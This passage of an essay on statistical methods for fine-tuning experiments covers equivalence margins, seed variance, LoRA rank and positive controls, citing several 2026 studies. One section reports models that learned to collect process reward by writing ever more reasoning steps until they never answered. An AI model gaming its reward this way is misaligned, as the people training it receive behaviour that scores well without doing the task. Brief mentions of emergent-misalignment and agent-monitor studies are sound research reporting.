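*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842 where it should use 1.282. This allows a 20% chance of failure on each side, so the chance of passing is about 60% rather than the stated 80%, which would require larger samples.

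Singh's data also show that models with similar scores can disagree on many problems. Two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but on 17.7% of the problems only one of them was right. The standard error of such a comparison is about √(disagreement rate / number of problems). If Fireworks also compared its models problem by problem, a standard error of 2.4 points implies that they disagreed on about 51 of the 300 problems. One method's model would have been right on 26 of these and the other's on 25.

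Researchers need to set the margin for equivalence before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick a margin that gives the conclusion they want. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance.

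Tomek and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest difference that would change a decision. For the incident reports, that might be the smallest improvement worth several weeks of annotation. Without such a basis, Lakens proposes the smallest margin for which the available data give enough power. With 300 placement problems, that margin would be about 7 points, so the untuned adapter's 6.67-point deficit would have counted as negligible, even though tuning the learning rate nearly closed it.

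### More test problems do not replace more training runs

The placement interval describes uncertainty about the test problems. It doesn't show how much the scores would change if Fireworks trained both models again with new seeds, and adding test problems would not reduce that variation.

Scores can vary widely from one random seed to another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used rank-32 adapters to train language models to reason in Greek. Three runs on a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters, differing only in seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The usual error bar for the 1,000 test questions was ±3.4 points, less than half the 7.7-point range between seeds.

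The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of √2 × 4.4, or 6.2 points, however many questions the test contained. It would take about 83 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of showing that the two are equivalent within 2 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It could plausibly be as low as 2.3 points, but even then each method would need 23 runs. The placement runs may vary less, since both the model and the task are different.

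Running more seeds can be an inefficient way to make up for a small test set. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared two kinds of agent in a simulated grid world. Measuring the gap between them to within 5 points required 21 seeds if the conclusion covered only the 64 test maps, but 178 if it also covered new maps. Adding maps would have been better than adding seeds. A fine-tuning experiment likewise needs enough runs to support a claim about the method and enough test items to support a claim about the task.

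### Reward density and the rank an adapter needs

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested a prediction about when low-rank adapters should fail. If a rank-1 adapter is enough for reinforcement learning because a right-or-wrong reward carries so little information, a more informative reward should require a higher rank. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with three kinds of reward. The outcome reward gave one score per answer, the process reward gave one per reasoning step, and distillation gave one per token, based on how a larger model would have continued.

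Gernitis combined each reward with five ranks and full fine-tuning, and used three seeds for each combination, making 54 runs. Accuracy on 100 new problems was 37.5% before training and changed as follows:

| Rank | Outcome reward | Process reward, at its peak | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
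| 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

Accuracy did not rise consistently with rank for any reward. These results are too noisy to falsify the prediction, although Gernitis concludes that they do. With the outcome reward, rank 4 scored 8.6 points below full fine-tuning, yet rank 1 almost matched it. Too little rank can't explain a deficit that disappears at a lower rank, so differences of this size can arise by chance.

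The outcome runs rule out a severe shortage at rank 1. Based on the spread between seeds, the 90% interval for rank 1's score minus full fine-tuning's is roughly −6 to +5 points on these 100 problems. Full fine-tuning gained 17.8 points, so rank 1 probably achieved at least two-thirds of that gain. Distillation should have needed the highest rank, but full fine-tuning gained only 4.5 points in those runs. The interval for the same difference is about −3 to +4 points, so rank 1 could have lost more than half of the gain without the experiment detecting it.

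The lowest rank tested may also have been too high to reveal a difference. Each run made 1,600 attempts, so the outcome reward supplied at most about 1,600 bits. By Gernitis's rule, a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix of this model can hold about 8,000. If the process reward also needed less capacity than rank 1 provides, both rewards would appear to need rank 1, even if one needed far more capacity than the other. Distillation, with up to 2.5 million token scores per run, could have come closer to the limit of a rank-1 adapter on all layers, which is about 2 million bits, but nobody has measured how much information those scores carried. Longer runs, or adapters on a single matrix, would test the prediction better.

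The project's runs with the process reward gave a much clearer finding about rank. Accuracy fell to zero by about step 80 at every rank and with full fine-tuning, because the models had learned to collect reward by writing more and more steps and ran out of space before answering. Since this happened both with a rank-1 adapter and with no adapter, a rank that was too low or too high can't have caused it.

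### Three interventions and their vanishing successes

Some null results look like successes at first. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to make small language models check their work and admit uncertainty. The April 2026 paper covers three Qwen models, one Gemma and one SmolLM, ranging from 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters.

The first intervention trained LoRA adapters on answers that showed the desired habits. The second weakened selected attention heads while the model was running. The third left the model unchanged and used a linear probe on its final hidden state to predict whether an answer was correct, so that the system could add a note of caution when it probably wasn't. Each produced an early success that disappeared:

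| Intervention | First result | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, coding score | Up 15.3 points | Down 8.0 points with a longer answer limit |
| Adapter, judged self-awareness | Up 33.9 points | Down 0.32 on a 25-point scale with identical scoring |
| Weakened attention heads | One apparent success in five attempts | Failed with another seed |
| Probe for correct answers | AUC of 0.683 | AUC of 0.516 on new questions |

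The adapters had learned something, since Qwen3-0.6B picked up phrases such as "let me reconsider". But after being told that an answer was wrong, it corrected 7.5% of its mistakes, compared with 10.5% before training. The new phrases make this null result more informative, because if nothing had changed, the learning rate might have been too low.

Sadasivan describes two ways the probe failed. Gemma wrote correct and incorrect answers about French cooking in the same confident style, and Sadasivan argues that its final hidden state reflected that style rather than whether the answers were correct. SmolLM answered 56% of the original questions correctly but only 9 of the 193 new ones, so the probe had almost no correct answers to detect.

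The failure for Gemma is better established than the one for SmolLM. Sadasivan required an AUC of at least 0.63 on the new questions. Gemma answered 55 of 193 correctly, which gives a standard error of about 0.05, so its AUC of 0.516 is good evidence that the probe's true value is below 0.63. SmolLM had only nine correct answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.10, so its AUC of 0.519 is compatible with a true value above 0.63.

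The Gemma result doesn't show that the hidden state lacks information about correctness. Gemma answered 58% of the old questions correctly but only 28.5% of the new ones, so the new questions were probably different in kind. Training a probe on some of the new questions and testing it on the rest would show whether the information was missing or the old probe had failed to transfer.

Sadasivan limits the conclusion to these methods, models of this size and tasks scored by another language model. Even within those limits, no intervention was tested on all five models. The main adapter results come from three models, and the other two interventions were each tested on two. The study also did not vary the amount of data while keeping the adapter fixed, so it can't show whether more examples would have helped.

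### Planting an effect to test the test

A positive control checks whether a measurement can detect a known effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used one before reporting that a model's loss had no unusually flat directions. Near an ordinary minimum, loss grows with the square of the distance from it, so the exponent is 2. The study first constructed an unusually flat direction with an exponent of 4, and the measurement returned 4.00. It then returned about 2 for every real direction tested. This null result is convincing because the same method had just detected the exponent of 4.

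Planting effects of several sizes also shows how small an effect the test can detect. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tried to match partly trained networks that would respond alike to a change in training. Adding 15 internal measurements improved the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo versions, which shuffled part of those measurements between runs, did at least as well. Truong then added a known signal of increasing strength to the measurements. The test detected it reliably only at 0.710, whereas the real measurements contained a signal of 0.092 on the same scale. The null result is therefore evidence against a strong signal, but the test would probably have missed one as weak as 0.092.

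A control that works in one model may fail in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) removed directions that should have affected how well a model predicted particular concepts. Its test detected the change in 100% of cases at layer 8 of Pythia-160m, but in 7% at layer 8 of the larger Pythia-410m. The control itself had failed in the larger model, where the removal usually had the opposite of its intended effect.

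Positive controls also don't make up for a small sample. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a physiological experiment that passed its controls and found no effect, but 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found differences of at most 2.6 points in six control comparisons of AI agents. It reports that these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 17 to 23 points, and it rightly does not call the results equivalent.

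For the incident reports, the researcher can reduce the variance of the base model's hidden states in some directions until the participation ratio falls from 120 to 110. If her measurement doesn't detect this change, she can't use it to rule out a collapse of that size. She also needs a positive control for the training itself. This should be a run that she expects to cause collapse, such as training on 50 near-identical texts at a high learning rate.

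### When more data or more rank does not help

A null result counts against a suspected cause only if the researcher has evidence that training worked, used a measurement that can detect a planted effect, tested a wide enough range of data sizes or ranks, and set in advance the margin within which an effect counts as negligible. Two published null results meet these conditions to very different degrees.

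In the Greek experiments, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that 15,607 and 62,562 reasoning examples both led to a score of 69.5. On CIFAR-100, Zhang, Fang and colleagues found that raising the rank from 1 to 512 increased test accuracy by only 0.6 points:

| Condition | Four times more data, Greek reasoning | 512 times the rank, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training took hold | Greek reasoning rose from 0% to about 98%, but accuracy did not improve on the base model | Training loss halved as the rank rose |
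| The test can detect an effect | Only a large one, because seeds differ by up to 7.7 points | The same ranks raised accuracy on MNLI by 6.5 points, though in a different model |
| The range is wide enough | Not for scarcity, as even the smaller set is large | Yes, from the lowest possible rank |
| 90% interval, for a margin of 2 points | About −10 to +10 | About −0.4 to +1.7, ignoring variation between runs |

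The Greek result provides almost no evidence about whether 50 examples are too few. The CIFAR-100 result is fairly good evidence that rank hardly mattered on that task, although repeated runs would make it stronger.

On MNLI, accuracy rose from 60.4% at rank 1 to 66.9% at rank 512, but by only 0.5 points between ranks 32 and 64. A researcher who compared just those two ranks could easily have missed the trend.

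Too few seeds can leave a null result inconclusive, even when a study tests a wide range of ranks. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), ranks 4 and 64 differed by 0.006 on a score from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.047 across three seeds. The 90% interval for the difference is about −0.07 to +0.08. The study treats rank 2 as too low because it scored about 0.06 less than rank 64, but the interval allows an equally large deficit at rank 4. The study had earlier concluded from single seeds that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only in larger models, but that pattern disappeared with three seeds.

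O'Neill and colleagues used a single learning rate and a fixed α, and found only small differences between ranks 8 and 128. The theory in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* suggests that, with α fixed, this learning rate did not favour low ranks over high ones.

In the hypothetical incident-report experiment, the participation ratio after training on 50 reports was 40 at rank 16 and 42 at rank 64, with a standard deviation of 5 across runs. Suppose the researcher had set a margin of 10 dimensions, one-eighth of the 80 lost. With three independent runs at each rank, the 90% interval for the difference would be about −7 to +11, which extends past the margin, so the result would be inconclusive. With nine runs at each rank, the interval would be about −2 to +6, and she could conclude that raising the rank to 64 makes no important difference with these 50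 reports. She would still have to repeat the comparison with 5,000 reports before ruling out an important effect of rank more generally.
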